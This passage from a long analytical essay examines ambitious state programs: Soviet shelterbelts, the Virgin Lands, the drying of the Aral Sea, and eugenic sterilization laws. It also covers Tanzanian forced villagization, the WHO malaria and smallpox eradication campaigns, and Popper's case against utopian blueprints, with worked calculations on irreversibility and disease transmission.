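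The 1948 plan drew on ecological knowledge. After the drought of 1891, a commission under the soil scientist Vasily Dokuchaev had recommended shelterbelts, and foresters kept trial plantations on the steppe from then until the German invasion. The plan specified which trees and shrubs suited each of 19 types of soil. Farm members earned ten extra days' pay per hectare if at least 80 percent of the trees survived their first year, and fifteen if more than 85 percent survived. This was a better incentive than a bonus for the number of trees planted, provided that someone counted the surviving trees accurately and honestly.

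The historian Stephen Brain argues that forestry experts had influence with Stalin and persuaded him to fight drought with careful science. Hamblin (2013), in *Was Stalin an Environmentalist?*, reports that other historians found Brain's case compelling, though some still doubted that Stalin deserved to be called an environmentalist. The historian Paul Josephson is more critical, and says in *The Stalin Plan for the Transformation of Nature* that officials neglected science when it interfered with their grand visions.

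Both views have some support, because the planting instructions were careful but the schedule was rushed. By official figures, which Josephson warns were often exaggerated, Soviet farms planted 468,000 hectares of shelterbelts between 1927 and 1941. The new plan required them to work more than ten times as fast, under 100,000 local leaders who had taken courses of two or three weeks. Lysenko made matters worse by having trees planted in dense clusters, a method that failed completely.

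More than half of the seedlings planted between 1949 and 1953 died. Workers completed only 46 percent of the eight great belts, and the government scaled back the plan after Stalin's death in 1953 and eventually abandoned it.

*Legacy of the great plan of environment transformation in Russia* (Mazurov and Slipenchuk, 2021) gives a much more favorable account, reporting that the plan's measures raised grain yields by 30 percent and vegetable yields by 50 to 75 percent, with results beginning to appear in the first years. The trees can hardly have contributed much to the early gains, since a three-year-old oak is too small to shelter a field. Farms were also getting more machinery and investment in those years, as Mazurov and Slipenchuk note.

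Evidence from older trees is more convincing. *Ecological and Agrochemical Assessment of the Kamennaya Steppe Soils under Forest Cenosis* examined plantations 65 to 68 years old at one of Dokuchaev's sites. The dark, fertile upper layer of soil was 73 centimeters deep under the trees and 42 centimeters on plowed slopes. Damage from plowing may explain part of that gap, and nobody farms the soil under a belt. At Djanibek, in a drier region near the Volga, DESIRE's *Forest belts* records 60 years of successful trials but says that the trees needed too much regular maintenance to be affordable on a large scale.

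When a farm's seedlings died, its field stayed nearly unchanged. The successful plantings were also reversible, and people cut down many of the belts after 1953.

### The Virgin Lands

In February 1954 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would raise its grain output 35 to 40 percent above the 1953 level by plowing up untouched steppe. *Sixty years of the Virgin Lands Campaign in Russia and Kazakhstan* (Prishchepov, Petrick and colleagues, 2015) reports that the plowing target grew from 30 million hectares to 40 million, an area nearly as large as California. Georgy Malenkov, then prime minister, called the plan an opportunistic adventure. He wanted to plow only 20 million hectares and spend more on fertilizer and machinery for existing farms. Khrushchev won the argument, probably in part because the state lacked the capital for Malenkov's approach.

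Farmers were already using the best land. Much of the new land received less than 300 millimeters of rain a year, and in some places frost came as early as August. The planners assumed at least two or three good harvests every five years.

The campaign began well. Young volunteers and tractor crews plowed 11 million hectares in 1954, and the country harvested an additional 14.7 million tons of grain, although crops rotted in many fields because there were too few machines to harvest them. This success encouraged the government to expand faster, and the plowed area reached 30 million hectares by the end of 1955. Drought ruined that year's harvest, but the new lands produced 64 million tons in 1956. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Virgin Lands Campaign* puts the whole country's 1956 harvest at 125 million tons, then a Soviet record.

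No later harvest in Khrushchev's campaign matched the one in 1956, even though farmers were working more land. Plowing had removed the grass whose roots held the soil. When drought stopped the wheat from growing, nothing covered the ground, so the wind picked up the soil and dropped it on other crops. According to San José State University, the dust storms were particularly bad in 1960 and 1962. In the drought of 1963, Kazakhstan harvested only about 300 kilograms per hectare. That was not even enough to seed the next year's crop, and the Soviet Union had to buy about 10 million tons of grain from its capitalist rivals.

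Wind erosion damaged an estimated 7 million hectares. In some areas the soil lost nine tenths of its humus, the decayed plant matter that makes it fertile. The fields also broke up the range of the saiga, a steppe antelope, which led to inbreeding and higher mortality.

The campaign partly succeeded. After 1965 farmers used more fertilizer and took measures against erosion, and the average wheat yield in Kazakhstan rose from 710 to 890 kilograms per hectare. Northern Kazakhstan became one of the world's important grain regions. By Soviet accounts, the state invested 44 billion rubles in the new lands up to 1960 and earned 76 billion. Those accounts measured the value of the grain and taxes, so they would not have shown the loss of soil.

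After the Soviet Union collapsed, farm subsidies fell by about 90 percent, and farmers in Russia and Kazakhstan abandoned roughly half of the plowed land. Much of it began to turn back into steppe, so the damage was partly reversible. Prishchepov and colleagues estimate that erosion had released more than 920 million tons of carbon from the soil and that the abandoned land was absorbing about 24 million tons a year. At that rate, the soil would take almost 40 years to regain the lost carbon. They conclude that Malenkov's smaller plan would probably have been better.

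### How irrigation emptied the Aral Sea

The Aral Sea, between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was once the world's fourth-largest lake. The Amu Darya and the Syr Darya feed it after crossing deserts with plenty of sun and almost no rain. Soviet planners wanted to use the rivers' water to grow cotton and other crops. In 1939, 160,000 laborers with picks and shovels built the 270-kilometer Great Fergana Canal in 45 days. As with the Virgin Lands, the benefits came before the damage. Josephson reports that harvests of cotton, sugar beets, rice and corn grew substantially.

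The sea has no outlet, so it loses water only by evaporation. It stops shrinking when

area × net evaporation = inflow

Net evaporation from the Aral Sea, meaning evaporation minus rainfall, is roughly one meter a year, so each cubic kilometer of river water that flows in annually sustains about 1,000 square kilometers of sea. A canal that diverts ten cubic kilometers a year will therefore eventually dry out about 10,000 square kilometers.

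Salt stays behind when water evaporates, so if the sea loses nine tenths of its volume, the remaining water becomes up to ten times as salty. The Aral began with about 10 grams of salt per liter, less than a third as much as the ocean, and its fish could not survive the change. Boats caught tens of thousands of tons of fish a year around 1960, but commercial fishing ended in the early 1980s. By then the shore had also moved far from the ports. *China-Central Asia cooperation brings hope to Aral Sea restoration* (Gou, 2026) describes fishing vessels rusting on the desert floor at Muynak, a former port in Uzbekistan.

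Salt covered the exposed seabed, along with fertilizer and pesticide residues that had drained from the cotton fields. Wind carries the contaminated dust onto farms and into towns. Doctors in Karakalpakstan, the part of Uzbekistan south of the sea, have reported high rates of anemia, tuberculosis and lung disease. It is difficult to say how much of this illness the dust caused, because the same people were poor, drank polluted water and worked in fields treated with pesticides. The sea's decline contributed to their poverty, but irrigation would have polluted their drinking water even if the sea had not shrunk.

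Some planners may have expected the Aral Sea to shrink. Josephson writes that a Stalin-era canal project was to take about a quarter of the Amu Darya, lowering the Aral "catastrophically as they must have known". This is his inference, but a reasonable one, since anyone who knew that the sea had no outlet could have worked out the effect. Officials also seem to have known that the local rivers could not meet every demand, since the government planned to bring water from Siberia before canceling the project.

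If Josephson is right, the planners knowingly let the sea shrink because they valued cotton more than fish, so better forecasts would not have prevented it. They may still have misjudged the harm, because a forecast of the water level would not have shown how far the dust would travel or how it would affect people's health.

### The partial recovery in the north

The Aral Sea has lost more than 90 percent of its area since the 1960s. Its northern part, in Kazakhstan, separated from the rest in 1987 and 1988 as the water level fell. In 2005 Kazakhstan and the World Bank completed the Kokaral Dam, which keeps most of the Syr Darya's water in the northern basin instead of letting it flow south. Fish returned, and Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Moves Forward with Second Phase of Northern Aral Sea Project* puts the annual catch after the project's first phase at 8,000 tons.

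The improvement has not been steady. The Central Asia Climate Portal quotes Kazakhstan's water minister as saying that the northern sea reached 27.1 cubic kilometers after the dam was built. It then lost about a third of that water, and by July 2026 it had regained nearly three fifths of the loss.

| Date | Volume of the northern Aral Sea |
|---|---|
| After the first phase | 27.1 km³ |
| Early 2023 | 18.4 km³ |
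| January 2026 | 23 km³ |
| July 2026 | 23.5 km³ |
| Target for the early 2030s | 34 km³ |

The figures for 2023 and January 2026 come from The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances Northern Aral Sea Restoration and Hydropower Development*. In July 2026 the same newspaper reported that salinity had fallen by 10 percent in a year, to 7.9 grams per kilogram, and that fishermen had caught 4,200 tons in six months. Official accounts of the longer trend differ. Orda.kz reports that the first phase cut salinity nearly fourfold, while Ak Zhaiyk, a Kazakh weekly, reported in October 2026 that salinity had halved over 20 years. The two accounts may use different starting dates.

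To reach the target, Kazakhstan plans to rebuild the dam and raise the water level to 44 meters above the Baltic reference level. The sea would then cover about 3,900 square kilometers. If net evaporation is one meter a year, the sea would need about 3.9 cubic kilometers of inflow annually to stay that size, and the water ministry guarantees only 2. The river may bring more in wet years, but a higher dam cannot make up the shortfall in dry ones. Li (2026) reported on the news site 365info that only 14 cubic meters a second were reaching the sea in August 2026, while farms were taking water for their crops. A full year at that rate would bring less than half a cubic kilometer. The ministry planned to increase the flow to 100–150 cubic meters a second before the growing season ended. Fishermen have asked it to enforce the limits on farms' water use more strictly.

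Even at its target size, the northern sea would cover only about 6 percent of the area the whole Aral covered in 1960. Elsewhere, the two governments are mostly trying to hold down the dust. Kazakhstan has planted or sown 1.1 million hectares of the dry seabed with saxaul, a desert shrub, and other salt-tolerant plants. Uzbekistan has covered about 2 million hectares since 2018, and Gou reports that salt storms there have become weaker and less frequent. Gou writes for China's state news agency about a project China supports, so independent dust measurements would be better evidence.

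### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) why a planner should be more reluctant to take a step that nobody can undo. A planner who compares only average benefits and costs will approve too many irreversible projects, because he ignores what he might learn by waiting. After he builds, he can no longer act on that information. This holds even if he does not mind taking risks.

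Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of returning 20 and a 40 percent chance of losing 20. A planner who waits will learn which result to expect and build only if it is good, but the delay reduces the return by 10 percent.

build now: 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (−20) = 4

wait, then decide: 0.9 × (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0) = 10.8

Building now looks worthwhile because its value, 4, is positive, but waiting is worth 6.8 more, entirely because it lets the planner avoid the bad result. If he learned nothing while he waited, he would face the same gamble, and the delay would reduce its value from 4 to 3.6.

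Irreversibility matters because a planner who can undo a mistake does not need to wait. If he builds now and can cancel a bad project at a cost of c, with no other loss, his average return is 12 − 0.4c, which is better than waiting if c is below 3. Shelterbelts are close to this case, since the state could stop planting and lose little more than seedlings and labor. Restoring the Aral Sea, by contrast, would mean giving up much of the irrigation on which millions of people now depend, and would not bring back the lost decades.

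The example assumes that the planner knows the odds and the payoffs, which nobody knew for the Aral Sea. It also assumes that waiting reveals the truth for certain, but this need not hold exactly. If a study gives the right answer with probability q, waiting is worth 18q − 7.2, which is more than 4 when q is at least 0.63.

A more serious difficulty is that planners may have to build in order to learn anything. Nobody could find out how the Kazakh steppe would respond to the plow without plowing some of it. In that case, the planner can start small. If he builds a twentieth of the project now and decides on the rest after seeing the result, the total is worth 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 10.8, or about 10.5, almost as much as if he could learn without building. Dokuchaev's trial plantations worked this way. Khrushchev's government plowed 30 million hectares in two years, so it had committed most of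 the land before it had seen more than one good harvest and one drought. A trial would also have had to last long enough to include the worst dust storms, which came six to eight years after the first plowing.

Delay can also do irreversible harm, because people may starve while a government puts off growing food. Soviet citizens had died of hunger as recently as 1947. With the numbers above, waiting is better only if it reduces the return by less than two thirds. In 1954 the risk of hunger was a reason to get more grain quickly, but Malenkov's plan was also meant to produce more grain, with half as much new land at risk.

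Waiting for more information is also useless to a planner who would build regardless of what he learned. If Soviet officials had already accepted the loss of the Aral Sea, a study confirming that it would dry up would not have changed their plans. It could have changed them only if the officials had counted the harm to fishermen and to people who breathed dust from the dry seabed, and had been willing to give up some of the cotton.

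## Eugenics, forced villages and two disease eradication campaigns

The Soviet and Chinese disasters all happened under one-party communist rule, so they cannot show whether a program can do great harm under other kinds of government. Eugenics is a useful comparison because both elected governments and the Nazis practiced it.

### What Galton wanted

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. In a 1904 London lecture, *Eugenics*, he said he wanted the "useful classes" to contribute more than their share of the next generation. He hoped to achieve this through research, publicity and social pressure, and did not mention sterilization. He thought very few unsuitable marriages would take place if people frowned on them as some frowned on marriages between cousins. According to *From eugenics to scientific racism*, he also favored financial incentives for healthy,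 mentally strong families to marry.

Galton knew that people disagree about what makes a good character, and he tried to avoid the question. He imagined zoo animals debating morality at night. Predators and prey would never agree on it, but every animal would rather be healthy than sick, and a good specimen of its kind than a bad one. He argued that eugenics could therefore produce the best specimens of each class and sect, then leave them to work out their common civilization. This was more tolerant than Fedorov's common task, since Galton thought a society in which everyone resembled Marcus Aurelius would be dull.

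But somebody still had to decide which classes were useful. Galton's list of good qualities included "manliness and courteous disposition", which were open to dispute. He dismissed objectors in advance by saying that nearly everyone except "cranks" would accept such a list. He wanted eugenics to enter the national conscience "like a new religion", although he warned that hasty action would discredit it.

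Galton predicted that in a eugenic nation, demagogues would have to play to "a more sensible gallery". His prediction points to a difficulty in judging any program to remake people, including Tsiolkovsky's plan to eliminate imperfect life. Unlike a dam, such a program can shape the values of the people who later judge it. If eugenicists choose which kinds of people are born, later generations will tend to have the qualities the eugenicists admired, and may approve of the program for that reason. Their approval would be weak evidence that the program had been right. The actual eugenics programs were too small to have this effect, and later generations condemned them.

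### Sterilization laws

Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, and more than 30 American states eventually had one. The Nazi government adopted its law in July 1933, and Sweden's parliament passed one the next year. Surgeons could rarely reverse sterilizations done under these laws.

| Country | Period | People sterilized | Rough yearly rate per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
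| United States | 1907 to the 1970s | More than 60,000 | 0.6 |
| Sweden | 1935–1975 | About 63,000 | 21 |
| Germany | 1934–1945 | About 400,000 | 50 |

The last column gives each total divided by the number of years and the average population. The Swedish rate is close to the German one, but the Swedish total includes many women who wanted the operation, especially in later decades. Others signed an application because officials had made the operation a condition for leaving an institution or having an abortion. Even if only a quarter of the Swedish operations were coerced, the rate of coerced operations would be about nine times the American rate.

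In Germany, special courts of two doctors and a judge ordered sterilizations, and several thousand people died from the operations. From 1939, German doctors and officials murdered more than 200,000 patients with disabilities or mental illnesses.

### The scientific errors

Many eugenicists treated "feeblemindedness" as a single inherited defect, but officials applied the label to people with little schooling, poor hearing or a child born outside marriage. Researchers who traced poverty and crime through a family blamed bad heredity, although relatives often share a home and neighborhood as well as genes. Galton's plan to collect records of "thriving" families had a similar flaw. He defined them as families whose children had risen well above their former classmates, but parents can give a child money and useful friends as well as ability.

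Sterilization would have worked slowly even if feeblemindedness had been a simple inherited condition. Suppose that people have it only if they receive a particular gene from both parents. If q is the gene's share of all copies in the population, then a fraction q² of people have the condition. If the state prevents all of them from having children, the gene's share after n generations is

q / (1 + nq)

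When 1 person in 100 has the condition, the gene's frequency, q, is 0.1, and nine tenths of its copies are in healthy carriers, to whom the law does not apply. Halving the number of people affected takes about four generations, or a century. When 1 person in 10,000 has the condition, it takes about 41 generations, or a thousand years.

The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917. It did not settle the matter, because the same formula gives a fall of 17 percent in the first generation for the more common condition, and the statistician Ronald Fisher, who supported eugenics, thought a reduction of that size was well worthwhile. Legislatures could use the arithmetic to estimate how fast the policy would work, but not to judge whether the diagnosis was sound or whether the state had any right to operate.

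Another scientific objection is weaker than it looks. Galton discovered that the offspring of exceptional parents tend to be closer to the average than their parents were. Facing History & Ourselves' *The Origins of Eugenics* argues that if this applied to humans, eugenics could not improve the population. But animal breeders face the same effect and still make progress. Their rule of thumb is

children's gain = heritability × parents' advantage

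If the chosen parents are 10 points above average and the heritability is one half, their children will be about 5 points above average. Galton's main problem was that he could not separate the effects of heredity in people from those of upbringing.

### Why democracies kept the laws

American courts had struck down several early sterilization laws, so Virginia's officials arranged a test case for theirs. They chose Carrie Buck, a teenager whose foster parents had sent her to a state institution after she became pregnant. She said that their nephew had raped her. The officials claimed that Buck, her mother and her baby were all feebleminded, though the baby later made her school's honor roll. Buck's lawyer, a former director of the institution, called no witnesses. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one.

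The courts, newspapers and elections that can correct such errors in a democracy were of little use to people like Buck. Patients in institutions had few allies and often could not vote, while the directors who wanted to sterilize them could save money by sending them home afterward. Reformers on the left and right supported the laws. In Sweden, the Social Democrats who were building the welfare state also worried about its cost. Voters could not easily see the policy fail, because its supporters promised benefits to future generations. Virginia did not repeal its law until 1974.

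Sterilization laws did less well where opponents were organized. In July 1931 the British House of Commons voted 167 to 89 against a bill that would have allowed only voluntary sterilization. Many Labour members saw it as an attack on the working class, and the Catholic Church, which had condemned eugenic sterilization the year before, campaigned against such laws in many countries.

The Soviet Union had no comparable program, although nobody there could have organized such opposition. Soviet biologists had founded eugenic societies and journals in the 1920s, but critics attacked the field as "bourgeois" at the end of the decade. The American geneticist Hermann Muller tried to revive it. According to Indiana University's *Muller mss., 1910-1967*, he had gone to Berlin in 1932 and accepted a post in Leningrad as Nazi persecution grew. In *Out of the night* (1936), Muller proposed using artificial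 insemination to spread the genes of people with exceptional intelligence and concern for others. He sent the idea to Stalin in May 1936. "True eugenics can only be a product of socialism," he wrote, as quoted in *Resonance*, a chapter on Soviet eugenics. Stalin did not adopt the proposal, and Muller left the country the next year.

### Tanzania's villages

Julius Nyerere, who led Tanzania from 1961 to 1985, wanted farmers to move from scattered homesteads into villages. The economist Brad DeLong quotes his reasons in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), a review of Scott's book. Nyerere said that without villages, the country could not provide schools, hospitals or clean water, and farmers could not use tractors. Much of this was sensible, since a well or a clinic serves more people when they live nearby.

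Nyerere at first insisted that people should move by choice, but most farmers stayed where they were. In November 1973 he ordered people to move into villages by the end of 1976. Officials and soldiers moved families by truck, and in some places they burned the old houses so that nobody could return. Nyerere had already argued that the state might sometimes have to make farmers grow a certain crop "until they realize that this brings them a more secure living", which assumed that farmers who disagreed with him would turn out to be wrong.

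DeLong writes that the government moved five million farmers and their families between 1973 and 1976. The Mises Institute, which campaigns for free markets, says that the government forcibly relocated more than ten million people between 1970 and 1976. The higher figure covers a longer period and may include people who already lived in places that the government registered as villages.

In the passages DeLong quotes, Scott describes how the moves damaged farming. Officials put many villages beside roads, on poor soil or on land unsuited to the crops people knew. Farmers who now lived far from their fields could not guard them against animals and pests. Crowding spread cholera among people and disease among livestock, and herders who had to keep their cattle near one village ruined the pasture. Tanzania had to import large amounts of grain in 1974 and 1975, though drought also reduced harvests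 in those years. But the villages made it easier to build schools, and enrollment rose steeply in the 1970s.

Tanzania had no famine on the scale of China's. Scott credits this partly to the weakness of the state and partly to the farmers, who ran away, smuggled, traded unofficially and worked slowly. Chinese villagers in 1959 had lost most of these defenses. The Tanzanian government also did not empty village granaries to meet a quota set before the harvest.

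### Testing Scott's four conditions

The table compares these cases with Scott's four conditions, all of which he considers necessary for a full-fledged disaster.

| Case | Simplified records | High-modernist belief | Authoritarian state | Weak civil society | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and Swedish sterilization | Yes | Yes | No | Only around the victims | More than 120,000 people sterilized, some by choice |
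| Nazi eugenics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 400,000 sterilized, then mass murder |
| Soviet eugenics under Stalin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No sterilization program |
| Tanzanian villages | Partly | Yes | Yes, but weak | Mostly | Millions moved, farming damaged, no mass famine |

These cases fit Scott's claim if a "full-fledged disaster" means mass death. Of the programs in the table, only the Nazi one led to that. The Soviet case does not contradict him, because he says only that the conditions are necessary. It does show that knowing the conditions is not enough to predict which plans a dictator will choose.

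Eugenics is harder to reconcile with Scott's view that high modernism could do good in parliamentary societies, where planners had to negotiate. Legislators in Virginia and Stockholm did not have to negotiate with the people they planned to sterilize. We could repair the theory by applying the last two conditions to those people instead of to the whole country. For Carrie Buck, the institution was in effect an authoritarian state, and she had no civil society to defend her. This repair seems right, but if we can choose whose freedom to measure after we know who suffered, we can make almost any case fit the theory.

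DeLong mainly complains that Scott's argument is not new. Scott blames the failures on planners' ignorance of what local people know, an argument Mises and Hayek had made against socialist planning decades earlier. DeLong, who calls himself a liberal Keynesian and no follower of theirs, finds it odd that Scott hardly credits them. Scott does not entirely side with them, however. He writes that large-scale capitalism also imposes uniformity, with the difference that "for capitalists, simplification must pay", and he says his book is not an argument for unregulated markets.

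DeLong also questions Scott's choice of examples. The book opens with German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species and eventually ruined the soil. Scott could have looked at English agriculture, where systematic experiments had produced a good understanding of crop rotation and soil nutrients. Expert planning improved farming there, so a theory of why such planning fails also has to explain why it worked in England.

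Neglect of local knowledge also explains some of these failures better than others. Tanzanian farmers knew which land flooded and which crops grew where, and officials could have chosen better sites by asking them. But the government moved millions of people in about three years, which left little time for expert surveys either, so haste may have done as much harm as faith in experts. In Virginia, a doctor who knew every family in his county could still have sterilized Carrie Buck, because she had no right to refuse.

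### The malaria campaign

The World Health Organization (WHO) ran two eradication campaigns that allow a closer comparison. Each targeted a single disease, so neither was a total program, but both had an all-or-nothing goal and confident planners.

Governments approved the malaria campaign in 1955. Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, explain why it seemed promising. Malaria spreads through mosquitoes, and the insecticide DDT kept killing them for months after it was sprayed on the walls of a house. Mosquitoes in Greece had already developed resistance by 1951, so supporters wanted to eradicate malaria before DDT stopped working.

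A mathematical model by the malariologist George Macdonald also favored spraying. A mosquito cannot pass on malaria until the parasite has matured inside it, which takes about ten days. In simplified form, transmission is proportional to

m × p^n / (−ln p)

where m is the number of mosquitoes per person, p is a mosquito's chance of surviving one day, and n is the number of days the parasite needs. Draining marshes to halve the number of mosquitoes halves transmission. Spraying that lowers daily survival from 90 to 70 percent cuts transmission by a factor of about 42, because few mosquitoes live long enough to infect anyone. But this works only if the mosquitoes land on sprayed walls. If half of them stay outdoors, transmission falls by only about half.

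The malaria campaign's planners assumed that they already knew enough, so they considered further research unnecessary. International money went only to countries that accepted the standard method, which excluded marsh drainage and protection against bites. WHO preferred to train new young staff because experienced malariologists kept adapting the plan to local conditions. Donald Henderson recalls in *Eradication* that the manual even specified which charts should hang on office walls. Henderson later directed the smallpox campaign, so he was not a neutral judge, but Nájera and his colleagues describe the same rigidity.

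WHO's expert committee tried to leave some room for judgment by advising teams to search harder for infections once the number became "manageable". Managers complained that this was vague, so the committee gave them figures, first fewer than 0.5 infections per 1,000 people a year and later fewer than 0.1. The committee also told managers to consider local experience, but managers soon treated the figures as thresholds for moving to the next phase.

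Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, had been the campaign's model country and recorded only 17 malaria cases in 1963. Its surveillance system then failed to react to four years of worsening signs, although doctors had known for decades that epidemics returned there periodically. By 1969 the country had more than half a million cases a year. The campaign had also lost most of its special funding in 1963, when the United States, which had provided more than 85 percent of it, stopped contributing. In 1969 WHO's member governments accepted that many countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should try to control it instead.

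*The Global Health System* credits the campaign with considerable success in 25 countries, most of them relatively rich or islands. Some of that progress might have happened anyway. Nájera and colleagues note that most of it came in places that already had good control programs, and *A sticky situation* mentions economic development as another possible cause. In tropical Africa, the planners had no workable method even at the start, as critics pointed out in 1955.

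### How the smallpox campaign changed course

When WHO intensified its smallpox campaign in 1967, the disease was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year in 31 countries. The plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of each population. There was a good reason for that figure. If each patient infects R other people when nobody is immune, an outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population exceeds

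1 − 1/R

Cohen (2019), in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, puts R for smallpox at about 3.5 to 6, which gives a herd immunity threshold of 71 to 83 percent. But this calculation assumes that the vaccine works and that unvaccinated people are spread evenly through the population.

*Smallpox* (Breman, 2021) reports that no more than a tenth of the smallpox vaccine in use in affected countries in 1967 met WHO's standards. In Central Java, a 1969 survey found that vaccinators had reached more than 95 percent of 23 million people, yet the region recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the people they had missed. WHO's experts responded by recommending 100 percent coverage. The easiest way for vaccinators to raise their totals was to vaccinate the same schoolchildren again, much as Soviet managers met output targets by producing goods that nobody needed.

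The alternative came from West and Central Africa. William Foege, an American epidemiologist who worked there, admits in *Confronting emerging infections* (1998) that "we didn't know how to eradicate smallpox when the eradication effort began". A year and a half into the work, his team stopped trying to vaccinate everyone and began looking for outbreaks. In the later form of this strategy that Breman describes, workers isolated each patient at home, brought food and posted a guard around the clock. They vaccinated everyone the patient had met, then the neighbors, then all residents within five kilometers.

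The formula still applied to this method. If a patient would infect five people, the team had to protect more than four of them, but it had to reach only the people near known cases instead of four fifths of a nation.

The new method depended on honest reports, which were as hard to get as honest harvest figures. Health workers sometimes hid cases because they expected punishment for letting the disease spread. In Bangladesh, surveys of facial scars showed that officials had been hearing of fewer than 5 percent of cases. The scars were evidence that the people reporting could not alter, which Gosplan rarely had. In India, the campaign paid 100 rupees to anyone who reported an unknown outbreak. Teams also came quickly after a report, and Cohen quotes Henderson's view that these visits encouraged reporting more than any number of government orders.

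Managers also began to judge the campaign by the number of cases, whereas earlier programs had counted vaccinations. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's official history, lists standards they adopted from 1974. Teams had to discover 75 percent of outbreaks within two weeks after the first patient fell ill and start containing each one within 48 hours. No new cases should appear more than 17 days later. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO's member governments declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

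The smallpox campaign adapted its methods but kept its goal, and some people could not refuse vaccination. Cohen quotes an epidemiologist who worked in Bangladesh: "When they locked their doors, we broke down their doors and vaccinated them." Another historian in Cohen's review says officials generally used such force carefully and after wide political agreement. The vaccine killed about one in a million first-time recipients, while the severe form of smallpox killed about three in ten patients. That difference in risk makes the coercion easier to defend than forced sterilization, which gave the patient no medical benefit, but some people were still vaccinated without their consent.

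### Flexible methods or favorable biology

Henderson thinks that smallpox eradication would very probably have failed without research and local improvisation, and says that the campaign learned from the malaria program's mistakes. The campaign was flexible partly because it had little money. WHO's budget provided only $2.4 million a year, which was too little for him to build a separate organization in every country. Senior WHO officials also opposed his research, arguing that the existing tools were good enough, as their predecessors had argued about malaria.

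Smallpox was also a much easier target.

| | Smallpox | Malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | From person to person | Through mosquitoes |
| Infection without symptoms | Very rare | Common |
| Immunity after infection | Usually lifelong | Partial and temporary |
| Main tool at the time | A vaccine that protected for years | Repeated spraying |
| New infections per patient | About 3.5 to 6 | Sometimes far more |

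A team can contain smallpox around each patient because even a schoolchild can recognize the rash. It can't contain malaria this way because many carriers feel well and mosquitoes carry the parasite from house to house. The official history of the smallpox campaign calls the disease's combination of features unique among human infections and warns against using the campaign as a template. Henderson says the campaign succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins" even with these advantages.

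We can separate the two explanations by comparing different methods against the same disease. Bangladesh stopped smallpox transmission after its program stopped trying to vaccinate 80 percent of the country and concentrated on the northern districts where cases were occurring. The virus had not changed, so biology cannot explain that improvement. But better vaccine and a simple two-pronged needle arrived in the same years, and according to the official history, they greatly reduced smallpox even in countries with poorly run programs. By the end of 1971, all but three countries in eastern and southern Africa were free of it. The new strategy probably mattered most in the places where smallpox was hardest to eliminate, such as densely populated parts of South Asia.

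The campaign against rinderpest, a cattle disease, followed a similar course. *A Novel Integrated and Labile eHealth System for Monitoring Dog Rabies Vaccination* reports that yearly mass vaccination worked in most countries but failed in Ethiopia, Uganda and Sudan, which then eliminated the disease within a few years by concentrating on infected herds.

The best evidence for a flexible approach to malaria comes from China. By 2011 it had eliminated the disease from most of its territory through local health workers who found and treated cases, which a specialist quoted by Nájera and colleagues described as "sensible semi-defiance of WHO dictates". WHO certified the whole country malaria-free in 2021. But malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them in Africa, decades after WHO dropped the single standard method.

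Accounts of the smallpox campaign may exaggerate the value of good management. Cohen reviewed 118 publications and found that most of the authors were senior American and European staff, who had an obvious reason to think their decisions mattered. Biology seems to explain most of the difference between the two campaigns' results. A more flexible malaria campaign would probably still have failed in tropical Africa, but its staff might have noticed the warning signs in Ceylon before the epidemic.

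Research can also save a program from years of wasted effort. WHO's campaign against yaws, a disfiguring skin and bone infection, began at about the same time as the malaria program, and its teams treated 50 million people with penicillin. According to Henderson, nobody checked systematically during the first ten years whether the campaign was working. When researchers later tested blood samples, they found that infections without symptoms were so common that eradication had never been possible.

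## Whether to aim at an ideal society at all

Earlier blood tests could have shown the managers of the yaws campaign that their plan would not work, but no test could have corrected the Soviet campaign against the kulaks, because its goal was wrong. The philosopher of science Karl Popper and the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin argued that a perfect society is also the wrong goal, even for people who mean well.

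### Popper's case against blueprints

Popper began his 1947 lecture *Utopia and Violence* with reasoning that he thought many sensible people would accept. An action is rational only if it serves some end. Politicians who want to act rationally must therefore draw up a blueprint of the ideal state before choosing their means. Popper called this approach utopianism and believed it led to violence.

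Popper's first premise was that people cannot use science to choose between ultimate ends. An engineer can learn from physics how to build a plow or an atomic bomb, but not which to build. People with different ideals may therefore be unable to settle their dispute by argument, and he compared them to followers of rival religions.

He added that rebuilding a society takes a long time, during which people change their minds. If the planners change their goal too, their earlier work may lead away from the new one, and after several changes they may end up back where they started. To avoid this, even planners who began with kind intentions have to keep the goal fixed and silence anyone who prefers a different one.

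Popper's third premise, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes it, was that planners who change many institutions at once cannot work out which change had which effect. He also thought they lose the feedback they need, because authoritarian governments discourage criticism. The Great Leap Forward illustrates both problems. The government introduced communes, communal kitchens and the sparrow campaign at nearly the same time, and economists are still trying to separate their effects.

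In Tanzania, Nyerere turned to force only after most farmers had declined to move to his villages, which fits the part of the argument about dissent.

Popper's alternative was piecemeal engineering, or reform by small, testable and reversible steps. A government changes one institution, such as unemployment insurance, and adjusts it after seeing the results. Popper thought governments should fight concrete evils such as poverty and disease and leave people to pursue happiness for themselves. He believed people could agree on evils more easily than on ideals, because those who suffer can describe what is wrong. He did not object to ambition itself, and he saw no reason an international court and police force could not work.

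Targeting concrete evils offers little protection unless reformers also proceed in small steps. Fedorov wanted to abolish death, which is as concrete as any evil. Eugenicists said they were fighting hereditary disease, and eight Supreme Court justices agreed with them.

It can also be hard to tell in advance which kind of reform a government is attempting. Popper at first regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, partly because he saw the revolution as progressive and few people yet knew the full facts.

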